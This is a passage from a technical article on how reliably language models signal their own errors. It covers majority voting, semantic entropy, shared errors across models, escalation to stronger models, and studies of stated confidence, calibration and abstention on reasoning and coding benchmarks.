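Dividing $H$ by $\log k$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose six of ten answers mean one half, whether written as "0.5" or "1/2", three mean two thirds and one means three quarters. Then $H$ is 0.90 and the scaled value is 0.39. The scaled value would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 1 if they all had different meanings. *Semantic Energy* (2025) sets out a version that gives more weight to answers to which the model assigned a higher probability.

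The grouping can go wrong. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 94% for language models that group short factual answers. Proofs are harder to group because a sound proof and a flawed proof of the same theorem reach the same conclusion, so comparing conclusions reveals no disagreement.

Comparing short and long reasoning is the closest analogue to comparing coarse and fine values. Some models, including Qwen3, can answer with their reasoning mode on or off, so a system can run both and compare the results. It can also draw samples one at a time and stop once enough agree.

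### When refinement converges on the wrong answer

Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that each sample is independently correct with probability $p$. A vote of five samples is correct if at least three are:

$$P = 10\,p^3(1-p)^2 + 5\,p^4(1-p) + p^5$$

For $p = 0.6$ this is 0.68, so voting helps. For $p = 0.4$ it is 0.32, so the vote is less accurate than a single sample. Larger votes widen the gap:

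| Samples | Vote correct if $p = 0.6$ | Vote correct if $p = 0.4$ | Two separate votes agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 57% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 96% |

The last column is the chance that two votes of the same size return the same answer. It applies to both values of $p$, because swapping "right" and "wrong" doesn't change how often the votes match. As the votes get larger, they almost always match in both cases, so a user who sees only how often they match can't tell which case applies.

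This complicates detecting problems beyond a model's competence. If competence means a success rate of at least 50%, voting makes the result worse on every problem with two possible answers that is beyond the model's competence.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common. If a model is right 30% of the time and its other samples are spread over seven wrong answers at 10% each, a large vote picks the correct answer. If 40% of its samples give the same wrong answer, the vote picks that one instead. The result therefore depends on how concentrated the errors are as well as on accuracy.

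In practice, majority voting makes a correct answer less likely on many hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model, although the Llama model's accuracy was close to chance even without voting.

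### Errors that repeat from sample to sample

More thinking does raise accuracy to at least half on many problems that models otherwise usually get wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, drawing eight samples per problem on five benchmarks. On average, fewer than half of the samples were correct on 37% of the problems with reasoning off, and on 14% with reasoning on. Each model's weights were the same in both conditions, so the reasoning itself must account for the difference.

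But the errors that remained were more alike. Suppose $n$ samples of a problem are wrong, and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$. The probability that two randomly chosen wrong samples match is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If four of five wrong samples agree, $C$ is 0.6. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, turning on reasoning raised the smaller model's average $C$ from 0.38 to 0.51. $C$ rose in all ten comparisons, and it still rose when Althoubi looked only at problems that gave the model trouble both with and without reasoning.

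Drawing more samples, or sampling more randomly, does little to break up such errors. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) drew 200 samples per problem on a set of competition mathematics problems. When the most common answer was wrong, it made up 65% to 87% of all wrong responses, depending on the model. On AIME problems, the range was 20% to 63%. In their main experiments, which used other kinds of questions, raising the randomness of sampling changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

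Semantic entropy can detect errors that vary from sample to sample, but not errors that every sample repeats. In a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues, cited by Althoubi, its discrimination was 0.88 for errors that varied across fifteen samples and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors repeated in all fifteen. This helps explain why results differ so much between benchmarks. Pishehvar and colleagues measured 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured 0.58 on TruthfulQA, where models often state misconceptions confidently.

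A high value can also be less impressive than it looks. On an artificial arithmetic benchmark, Pishehvar and colleagues found that semantic entropy did no better than multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations, which doesn't require running a model. On GSM8K, semantic entropy clearly beat a difficulty measure based on the number of steps in the reference solution, so there it added information about the answer.

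Agreement is still one of the better signals for reasoning models. In Althoubi's tests, its discrimination for Qwen3 with reasoning on was 0.92 to 0.94 on MATH-500 and 0.81 to 0.83 on the other four benchmarks. But good average discrimination doesn't make a high agreement score safe to trust. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which has no reasoning mode. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed less often, and the model was slightly more accurate.

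### Errors that different models share

Repeated samples come from one set of weights, so the obvious improvement is to ask several models. This works to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the rate at which both accept the same false claim as

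$$p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, the share that both accept is 4% when their errors are independent and 9.8% when their errors have a correlation of 0.36.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%,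 although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Models that learn from similar text can pick up the same misconceptions, but they can also agree for other reasons. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No option was correct, yet some pairs of models agreed well above chance, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also tested five methods of combining answers from five open models, with 25 samples from each. No method consistently beat a single sample on questions of fact, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasting.

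Correlation limits what extra votes are worth. If every pair among $k$ models has an error correlation of $\rho$, the group carries about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models graded the same items and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent votes. Even with an unlimited number of such models, the total could not exceed $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

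Choosing less similar models does help. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.80 between samples of one strong model and 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. With three answers each, the mixed group beat the repeated samples by 2.7 percentage points on average. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well their responses compress together. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers under majority vote than groups of similar ability. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that a consensus of different models can outperform verifiers trained to score each reasoning step if the models' errors are sufficiently uncorrelated.

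However, just using models from different developers may help little. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read models' verdicts, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, because that rate also depends on how often each model is wrong.

Some shared errors can be found without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of opposite statements, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error. Counting these contradictions gives a lower limit on the number of shared errors, as counting changed answers did in the rewrite test. The check misses the error when both models reject the true statement and accept the false one, because their answers are consistent.

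Choosing among several models' answers cannot help when all of them are wrong. Chen found that 67 models all failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could score above 94.8% on that set. On 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, every model tested failed on 10 of them. All models may therefore fail together more often on open-ended research problems than on multiple-choice benchmarks.

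### Where extra computation helps

Disagreement among samples is useful for saving computation. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once a consensus appears. It used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate of 60.3%. The rule correctly predicted that more samples would not change the result, but the result could still be wrong. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 10% of the time, five samples will all agree in 59% of cases, and almost all of those shared answers will be wrong.

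Using disagreement to improve accuracy is harder. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, choosing the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64, would have raised accuracy by 14 to 17 percentage points over a single sample. This figure is optimistic because the choice used the known answers. Rules based on agreement or entropy changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points compared with always drawing 64 samples.

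Extra thinking time raises the same problem. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that the harder questions may not be the ones where extra tokens (the word pieces that models write) improve accuracy. Some hard questions may be out of reach at any length. Three small Qwen3 models rewarded for longer reasoning did write more, but later increases in length tended to come with more repetition. The paper also cites work by Ghosal and colleagues in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point lowered its accuracy and made its answers more varied.

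*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles of adjustable size. Accuracy often fell by more than half beyond a certain size, and longer reasoning did not reliably prevent this. One possible reason is that larger puzzles need more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, moving $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so if each move is correct with probability 0.999, a solution succeeds 36% of the time with ten disks but only 2% of the time with twelve.

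### Length and expressed doubt as warnings

The amount of reasoning a model does can itself be a warning sign. In Althoubi's tests on open-ended mathematics, shorter outputs were more likely to be correct, and length had a discrimination of 0.76 to 0.97, compared with only 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked for whole-number answers. On problems above a model's capacity, the median correct response used about 2,100 reasoning tokens and the median wrong response used 2,700. Responses with no answer had a median of 6,400, usually because the model had reached its token limit. Running out of budget was therefore a much clearer warning than moderately long reasoning.

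Wrong reasoning can also be shorter. *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026) compared wrong solutions by Llama3-8B with correct ones by Qwen3-14B on logic problems, and the wrong solutions were about half as long. This comparison does not separate the effect of failing from differences between the two models. Within one model family, the difference in length did not hold, though wrong solutions were still more repetitive.

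Expressions of doubt are less useful than they seem. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, found that text-only models' answers were correct 14 percentage points less often when their reasoning contained doubt. But across eight attempts at the same question by Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, doubt made no clear difference to accuracy. Doubt seems to mark hard questions more than bad attempts. Althoubi found that counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" had a discrimination of 0.81 for one model, but only 0.47 after removing the effect of length.

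### Escalation to a stronger model

Escalation means passing a question to a stronger model when the first model's answer looks unreliable. It corrects an error only if the stronger model gets the question right. The benefit is greatest on questions of medium difficulty, because both models are usually right on easy questions and both are wrong on the hardest. Even a signal that perfectly detected the first model's errors would send many questions to a stronger model that can't solve them.

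Whether escalating difficult questions to another model helps depends on which models are paired. Chen escalated questions from GPT-5-nano, which scored 74.8%, to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 92.1%, when disagreement among five samples passed a threshold. On questions not used to set that threshold, accuracy was 11.4 percentage points higher than with random escalation at the same cost. Ding escalated within the GPT-4.1 family and reached at most 36% on GPQA Diamond, while the middle model alone scored 40%. Sending difficult questions to the largest model was a mistake because it scored only 33%.

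Sampling also costs money before the system has decided anything. If each question needs $k$ samples from the small model, one call to the large model costs $\gamma$ times as much as one sample, and the system escalates a share $r$ of the questions, then escalation is cheaper than always using the large model only if

$$k + r\gamma < \gamma, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \gamma > \frac{k}{1-r}$$

If a system draws ten samples from the small model and the large model costs twelve times as much, it must escalate fewer than one question in six to save anything. This gap is realistic, since Pishehvar and colleagues used two models about twelve times apart in size on GSM8K and improved accuracy by up to nine points over random escalation. On the factual questions in PopQA, they found that neither model had the necessary knowledge, so the remedy was to look up the fact.

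### Is there an order of convergence?

Numerical methods have a known order of convergence. If halving the spacing divides the error by $2^q$, the order is $q$. Simpson's rule has order 4 for smooth functions, so halving the spacing cuts the error by a factor of 16. A program can check this by halving the spacing twice and comparing the differences between successive estimates. If the differences do not shrink by a factor of about 16, the function is probably not smooth enough or the spacing is still too coarse.

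When answers are numbers, averaging $M$ independent estimates should divide the typical error by $\sqrt{M}$. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. On three of four data sets, pooling 14 or 15 models should have divided their persistent errors by 3.7 to 3.9, but divided them by only 1.00 to 1.04. On the fourth, the factor was 1.65 instead of 2.83. The random variation between samples behaved as if it were independent, but the models tended to miss the same items in the same direction, so averaging hardly reduced their persistent errors.

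When answers are either right or wrong, researchers can measure how much the error rate falls across a benchmark. Going from one sample to a vote of eight removed about a quarter of the reasoning models' errors on MATH-500 and 16% on Althoubi's other benchmarks. These averages can't serve as the saturation constant for a single problem, because the vote may turn a right answer into a wrong one. Nobody appears to have measured an order of convergence for individual reasoning problems.

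A model's report of its own progress doesn't fill this gap. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard, 2025) describes models trained to estimate what share of their eventual text they had already written. The best version was off by an average of 16 percentage points in mathematics. This measure of progress doesn't depend on whether the solution is right, so a model that is about to finish a wrong solution is correct to report 95%.

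### Redoing only the doubtful step

Adaptive quadrature can refine one interval without changing the others because the whole integral is the sum of the integrals over each interval. In a chain of reasoning, later steps usually depend on earlier ones, so correcting the third of twenty steps may mean redoing the seventeen after it.

A correction can still be small if the later steps follow easily from it. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) compares a base model with a stronger reasoning model token by token. The two disagree sharply at only a few points, mostly early in the solution and where the base model is planning. The average disagreement over the 100 tokens where they disagreed most separated correct from incorrect solutions better than entropy did. The method intervenes only where disagreement passes a threshold. This is the closest counterpart to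 local refinement, but it needs a stronger model as a reference, and disagreement won't reveal a mistake that both models make.

Comparing several solutions from the same model avoids the need for a stronger model. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the solutions that reached the majority answer, splits them into claims and checks whether matching claims imply each other. Solutions with the same answer can still contradict each other in their reasoning, and the contradiction suggests where to look for an error. Other methods locate the failing step by probing the model's activations.

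Models already correct some of their own errors without outside help. Nyandwi and colleagues looked at MATH-500 solutions in which another model had identified at least one reasoning failure. Reasoning models still reached the correct answer in 41% of these cases, compared with 18% for models without reasoning training. But on a test of logical reading, reasoning models recovered in only 11% of such cases, compared with 25% for the other models.

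All these repairs assume that the written steps produced the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* examined 697 solutions with wrong answers. In 434 of them (62%), the final number did not follow from the visible reasoning. In some of the solutions, the model settled on a number before it began counting and then confirmed it. Correcting a step in such a solution might not change the answer.

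## How accurate is the confidence that models state?

A stated confidence takes almost no extra computation, unlike sampling, rewording and checking. Users of commercial models may also have few alternatives, since providers generally don't give access to the internal data behind an answer. But a stated confidence is just more text from the same model. It isn't guaranteed to match the share of answers that are right, so people have to test whether it does.

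### How researchers ask

Some researchers ask a model to forecast its success on a problem before trying it. But a reasoning model can solve a short task in its hidden reasoning before giving the forecast. To prevent this, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) sets the reasoning budget to zero for short tasks, so its results on those tasks describe reasoning models with reasoning switched off.

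More often, the model answers first. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, told models to solve a question, reason about how sure they were, and then choose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Three of their reasoning models rarely reasoned about their confidence on their own, so the researchers forced them to. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tried four prompts. The first asked for an answer and the model's confidence in it, the second added step-by-step reasoning, the third asked for the model's confidence at every step, and the fourth asked for five candidate answers with a probability for each.

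A model can also reread its work. In a procedure that Mei and colleagues call introspection, the model receives its earlier reasoning and answer in a new session and states how likely the answer is to be right. It is not allowed to change the answer.

### Three studies that seem to disagree

Yoon and colleagues compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same four base models, each with about 32 billion parameters. All the models date from 2024 and early 2025. They answered questions from two factual sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, and from the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two multiple-choice exams. In 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set, the reasoning model did better on every measure of confidence.

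Higher accuracy alone does not explain why the reasoning models' stated confidence was more reliable. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, scored lower on NonambigQA than its non-reasoning counterpart (57% against 64%), but it had lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and higher discrimination (0.721 against 0.643). When the researchers removed the exploring and backtracking from models' reasoning, calibration became significantly worse.

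In the three exceptions, the non-reasoning model had better discrimination. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the multiple-choice format. The non-reasoning models tended to state 95% confidence when their result was among the options, and 85% when they had to choose the closest one. The list of options served as a partial check on the answer, somewhat like a residual, but an open research problem has no such list.

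Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, tested models of the same period and found that reasoning training improved calibration in mathematics, science and logic. On factual questions, the smaller reasoning models were usually worse calibrated than their counterparts without that training, and almost never answered "I don't know". On two sets of such questions, SimpleQA and FreshQA, the 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning training left 2,492 unanswered, its reasoning counterpart left 76, and a version with further reinforcement learning left 63. Accuracy hardly rose, so most of the extra answers must have been wrong.

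Mei and colleagues studied only reasoning models, all released between December 2024 and February 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini. They found that these models were typically overconfident and often stated confidence above 85% in wrong answers. The models became more confident in their wrong answers when they reasoned more deeply.

### Why the results differ

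Yoon and colleagues compare reasoning models with other models, while Mei and colleagues check whether reasoning models' confidence matches their accuracy. A reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be badly overconfident.

Yoon's and Zeng's groups both tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which has no special reasoning training, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained on long chains of reasoning written by a stronger model. In the table, the TriviaQA and NonambigQA figures come from Yoon and colleagues and the rest from Zeng and colleagues. Each cell gives the Instruct model's figure first, then R1-Distill's.

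| Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 10% → 66% | 0.752 → 0.240 | 0.695 → 0.813 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 39% → 63% | 0.411 → 0.217 | 0.603 → 0.798 |
| SuperGPQA (exam questions) | 31% → 48% | 0.446 → 0.352 | 0.644 → 0.659 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 72% → 73% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | 52% → 49% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 |
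| FreshQA (facts) | 35% → 36% | 0.438 → 0.483 | 0.732 → 0.769 |
| SimpleQA (facts) | 5% → 7% | 0.623 → 0.702 | 0.615 → 0.611 |

For this pair of models, discrimination rose on six of the seven sets and barely changed on SimpleQA. The conflict is therefore about calibration.

If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. For R1-Distill, this sum is between 69% and 90% on all seven sets, although its accuracy ranges from 7% to 73%. The model's average confidence depends only weakly on its accuracy, so its calibration looks good on a set where it happens to be right about three quarters of the time.

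On AIME, the same calculation gives an average confidence of 85% for the Instruct model and 90% for R1-Distill. The calibration error fell by two thirds because R1-Distill solved far more problems, even though its confidence was slightly higher. On TriviaQA, accuracy hardly changed and average confidence fell from about 85% to 77%, so the model did become more cautious there.

Mei and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. For three of the four models, calibration error rose almost exactly as accuracy fell across the five question sets. A model that always gave 90% confidence would show the same pattern, because its error would be 0.10 at 80% accuracy and 0.60 at 30%. The correlation was weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at −0.69, which suggests that its confidence followed its accuracy somewhat better. But each correlation is based on only five data points.

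The comparison also depends on which questions each model attempts. Zeng and colleagues measured calibration only on the factual questions that a model attempted, and R1-Distill attempted many that the Instruct model had declined. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions, gets 10 right and states 80% confidence each time. Its calibration error is 0.60. A second model gives the same 50 answers with the same confidence, but also attempts the other 50, gets 2 right and again states 80%. Its error is 0.68, although its calibration on the first 50 questions is the same. The higher error reflects a real problem, because the second model gives 48 more wrong answers, but the problem is that it attempts too many questions.

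Yoon and colleagues also used a different prompt, which made R1-Distill reason about its confidence, while Zeng and colleagues' main prompt had no separate step for this. That step may have improved Yoon and colleagues' results, although they report that it brought only limited gains. Testing both prompts on SimpleQA would show how much the prompt matters.

Model size also makes a difference. DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger than R1-Distill, had a calibration error of 0.324 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.515 for DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company. It was also more accurate than DeepSeek-V3, answering 30% of questions correctly compared with 21%. But it too declined far fewer questions on the two factual sets, 81 compared with DeepSeek-V3's 480.

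On AIME, low confidence became a much better sign of an error compared with chance, so one of Zeng and colleagues' warnings seems too pessimistic. They measured how well low confidence picks out wrong answers by the area under the precision-recall curve, and suggest that declines in it mean errors have become harder to separate from correct answers. On AIME it fell from 0.959 to 0.753. But flagging answers at random would score about the same as the share of wrong answers, which fell much further, from 90% to 34%.

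### What deeper reasoning does to confidence

Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning budget of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA, raising the budget from low to high increased accuracy by 10.8% and reduced calibration error by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about five points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and calibration error rose much more.

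Extra reasoning seems to raise confidence on both kinds of question, but accuracy rises faster than confidence only on GPQA. This makes sense if the model gets the other kind wrong because it lacks a fact, which more thinking can't supply.

The finding is also consistent with Yoon and colleagues' report that calibration improved steadily as their reasoning models worked through a question. They measured one model's confidence at many points within a chain of reasoning, whereas Mei and colleagues compared separate runs with different budgets. Yoon and colleagues also used easier questions. All three explanations (missing facts, low accuracy and confidence that stays high) apply together on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts on which Zeng and colleagues' best model scored only 30%.

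### What rereading does

One SimpleQA question asks what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. A model answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year is 1969. A second session checked the reasoning for flaws, noted that the date was based on rough guesses about the two men's careers, and lowered the confidence to 20%.

Mei and colleagues tried three versions of this rereading on their three hardest question sets. Asking models neutrally to think about their earlier reasoning slightly increased the average calibration error. Asking them to find flaws in it reduced the error, as did the same request with their original confidence left out, except on StrategyQA, an easier set. Calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

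These averages don't show whether rereading helps identify errors. Subtracting 20 points from every estimate would also lower an overconfident model's calibration error, and asking the model to find flaws might do little more than that. To find out, researchers have to compare how much confidence drops on right answers with how much it drops on wrong ones, as Kaddour and colleagues did for coding tasks.

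### Forecasting success on a whole task

An agent, a model that works through a task with tools, can spend a lot of time and money before anyone sees that it has failed. A forecast of success would help a user decide whether to start. Barkan and colleagues tested such forecasts in three experiments, with models as recent as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025.

In the first experiment, models forecast their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. All the models were overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they wouldn't. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this, although Claude models improved from one version to the next.

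The second experiment attached money to the forecasts. The model received nine job offers in a row, each for one Python task. It earned a dollar for success and lost a dollar for failure, and it could turn a job down. The prompt included all earlier offers and results. The researchers selected the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If it accepts a share $a$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $b$ of those it can't, its expected profit per offer is

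$$\tfrac{1}{2}a - \tfrac{1}{2}b = \frac{a-b}{2}$$

A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per offer. A model that accepts every offer earns nothing, because $a$ and $b$ are both 1, no matter how well its forecasts rank the tasks.

GPT-4.1 stayed close to this case. It kept accepting most jobs after repeated failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the jobs by the fifth offer, and its profit rose. It had not become better at telling which jobs it would complete, so it earned more because it became more selective and started to use the information already in its forecasts. At the ninth offer, all the models still predicted success more than half the time.

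The models' decisions were reasonable given their forecasts, but the forecasts were inaccurate. A job with probability of success $p$ earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ dollars on average, so a model that estimates $p$ at 80% should accept it.

The third experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix problems in real software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls and gave a new forecast after each one. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task. Discrimination was significantly better at the end than at the first step for only four of the ten models. The four reasoning configurations did no better than the rest.

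### Searching for bugs before giving an estimate

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a solution changes an average of 107 lines of code. A model wrote a solution, called a patch, and a second copy of the same model estimated the chance that it worked. The second copy could read files but could not run the tests. In one condition, it saw only the task. In another, it saw the finished patch. In a third, it was instructed to look for bugs in the patch before estimating.

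| Model | Actual success | Estimate from an ordinary review | Discrimination: task only | Discrimination: ordinary review | Discrimination: bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance of success at 77% on average, but it succeeded on 22% of tasks. If it had accepted every task under Barkan and colleagues' payment scheme, which awards $1 for a success and deducts $1 for a failure, it would have lost an average of 56 cents per task, whereas its estimates implied a profit of 54 cents.

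All three models discriminated somewhat better before they saw the patch than after an ordinary review of it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. But with only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for discrimination was 0.50 to 0.75 before it saw the patch and 0.46 to 0.70 after the review.

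Searching for bugs lowered the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. In one task, a patch was supposed to make a book catalogue return an extra identifier, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and estimated an 85% chance that the patch would work. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and estimated 25%.

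But this example is not typical of all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug search lowered confidence almost equally on patches that worked (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points). Relabelling the ordinary estimates with a standard statistical method cut the calibration error to 0.01, far lower than with the bug search. However, the relabelled estimates had a discrimination of only 0.58, so they would be little better than Model A's uniform 60% for choosing which patches to trust.

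For the other two models, confidence fell more on failed patches than on successful ones. The drops were 18 and 5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, and 16 and 8 points for Claude Opus 4.5. A useful check should produce this pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant. The search also cost 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review.

Even with the bug search, reviewers gave 45% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, compared with 72% of them in an ordinary review. A user who accepted every patch rated 70% or higher would still have accepted almost half of the failed ones.

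Estimates made partway through a task were no more reliable. After three quarters of the steps, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate had fallen from 58% to 17%, below its actual success rate, and its discrimination had fallen from 0.62 to 0.52. Its confidence fell about as much on tasks it would solve as on those it wouldn't. Barkan and colleagues had found that Claude Sonnet models instead became more confident as they worked. The two experiments used different models and tasks, and Kaddour and colleagues specifically asked about signs of confusion in their prompt, which may explain the lower estimates. A change in confidence halfway through a task is therefore weak evidence of whether the model will succeed, unless someone has tested that model with that prompt.

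### Declining a problem

A model can also give its forecast as a decision. Yang and colleagues told models to choose, before trying a question, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger system. Without special training, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters scored 0.49 to 0.53 in mathematics, on the scale where 1 is perfect. That is little better than the 0.45 a program would score by attempting everything, if 82% of the problems are solvable. The larger models did no better than the smallest.

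Two OLMo2 models, from another open family, scored 0.74 and 0.67 without special training. A model that always made the same choice could not score above 0.5, so their decisions contained information about which problems they could solve. One possible reason is that the test mixed school word problems with AIME problems. A model that can solve the word problems but almost none of the AIME problems only has to tell the two kinds apart.

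The best-known case of a model declining a problem is from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. An experimental OpenAI reasoning model solved five of the six problems and, according to the company's researchers, gave no answer to problem 6. If their account is right, the model handled all six problems as a user would want, because it gave no false proofs and didn't withhold any correct ones.

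But the model failed to solve only one problem in this sample. Its abstention on that problem is compatible at the 95% level with a model that abstains on as few as 5% of the problems it can't solve. It is also unclear whether the model rejected its own attempts or ran out of time, and the same distinction matters for Aletheia's missing answers on *First Proof*. The company chose to report this case, which doesn't show how often the same model wrote false proofs in other tests. GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses to false statements, none of which claimed a proof, are much better evidence that a newer model can refrain from claiming one.

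### Figures for current models

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), measures how models handle facts they don't know. The company revised it in October 2026. In the original scoring, a correct answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and declining scores zero, on a scale from −100 to 100. Claude Opus 5.5 led the October results with 48.

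That score alone doesn't show how often the model is wrong. On 100 questions, a model could score 48 by answering 48 correctly and abstaining on 52, or by answering 74 correctly and 26 incorrectly. The benchmark therefore has a separate hallucination rate. In the original version, this is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2% on this measure in November. That was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If the model gets exactly 45 of 100 questions right, it gets about 2.3 wrong (4.2% of the other 55) and declines nearly 53, so about 5% of its answers are wrong. If the 4.2% referred to all questions instead, 8.5% of its answers would be wrong.

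Either result would be a large improvement on the small reasoning models of 2025, which answered almost everything. But the hallucination rate counts only the cases where a model failed to warn. The model may have been able to answer some of the 53 declined questions correctly, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The benchmark also doesn't test whether stated confidence is calibrated.

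Factual questions also remain harder than reasoning questions for the strongest models. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 78% on the reasoning half of HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert questions, but 58% and 50% respectively on the knowledge half. If these models' confidence varies as little between subjects as R1-Distill's did, they will be more overconfident about facts than about reasoning.

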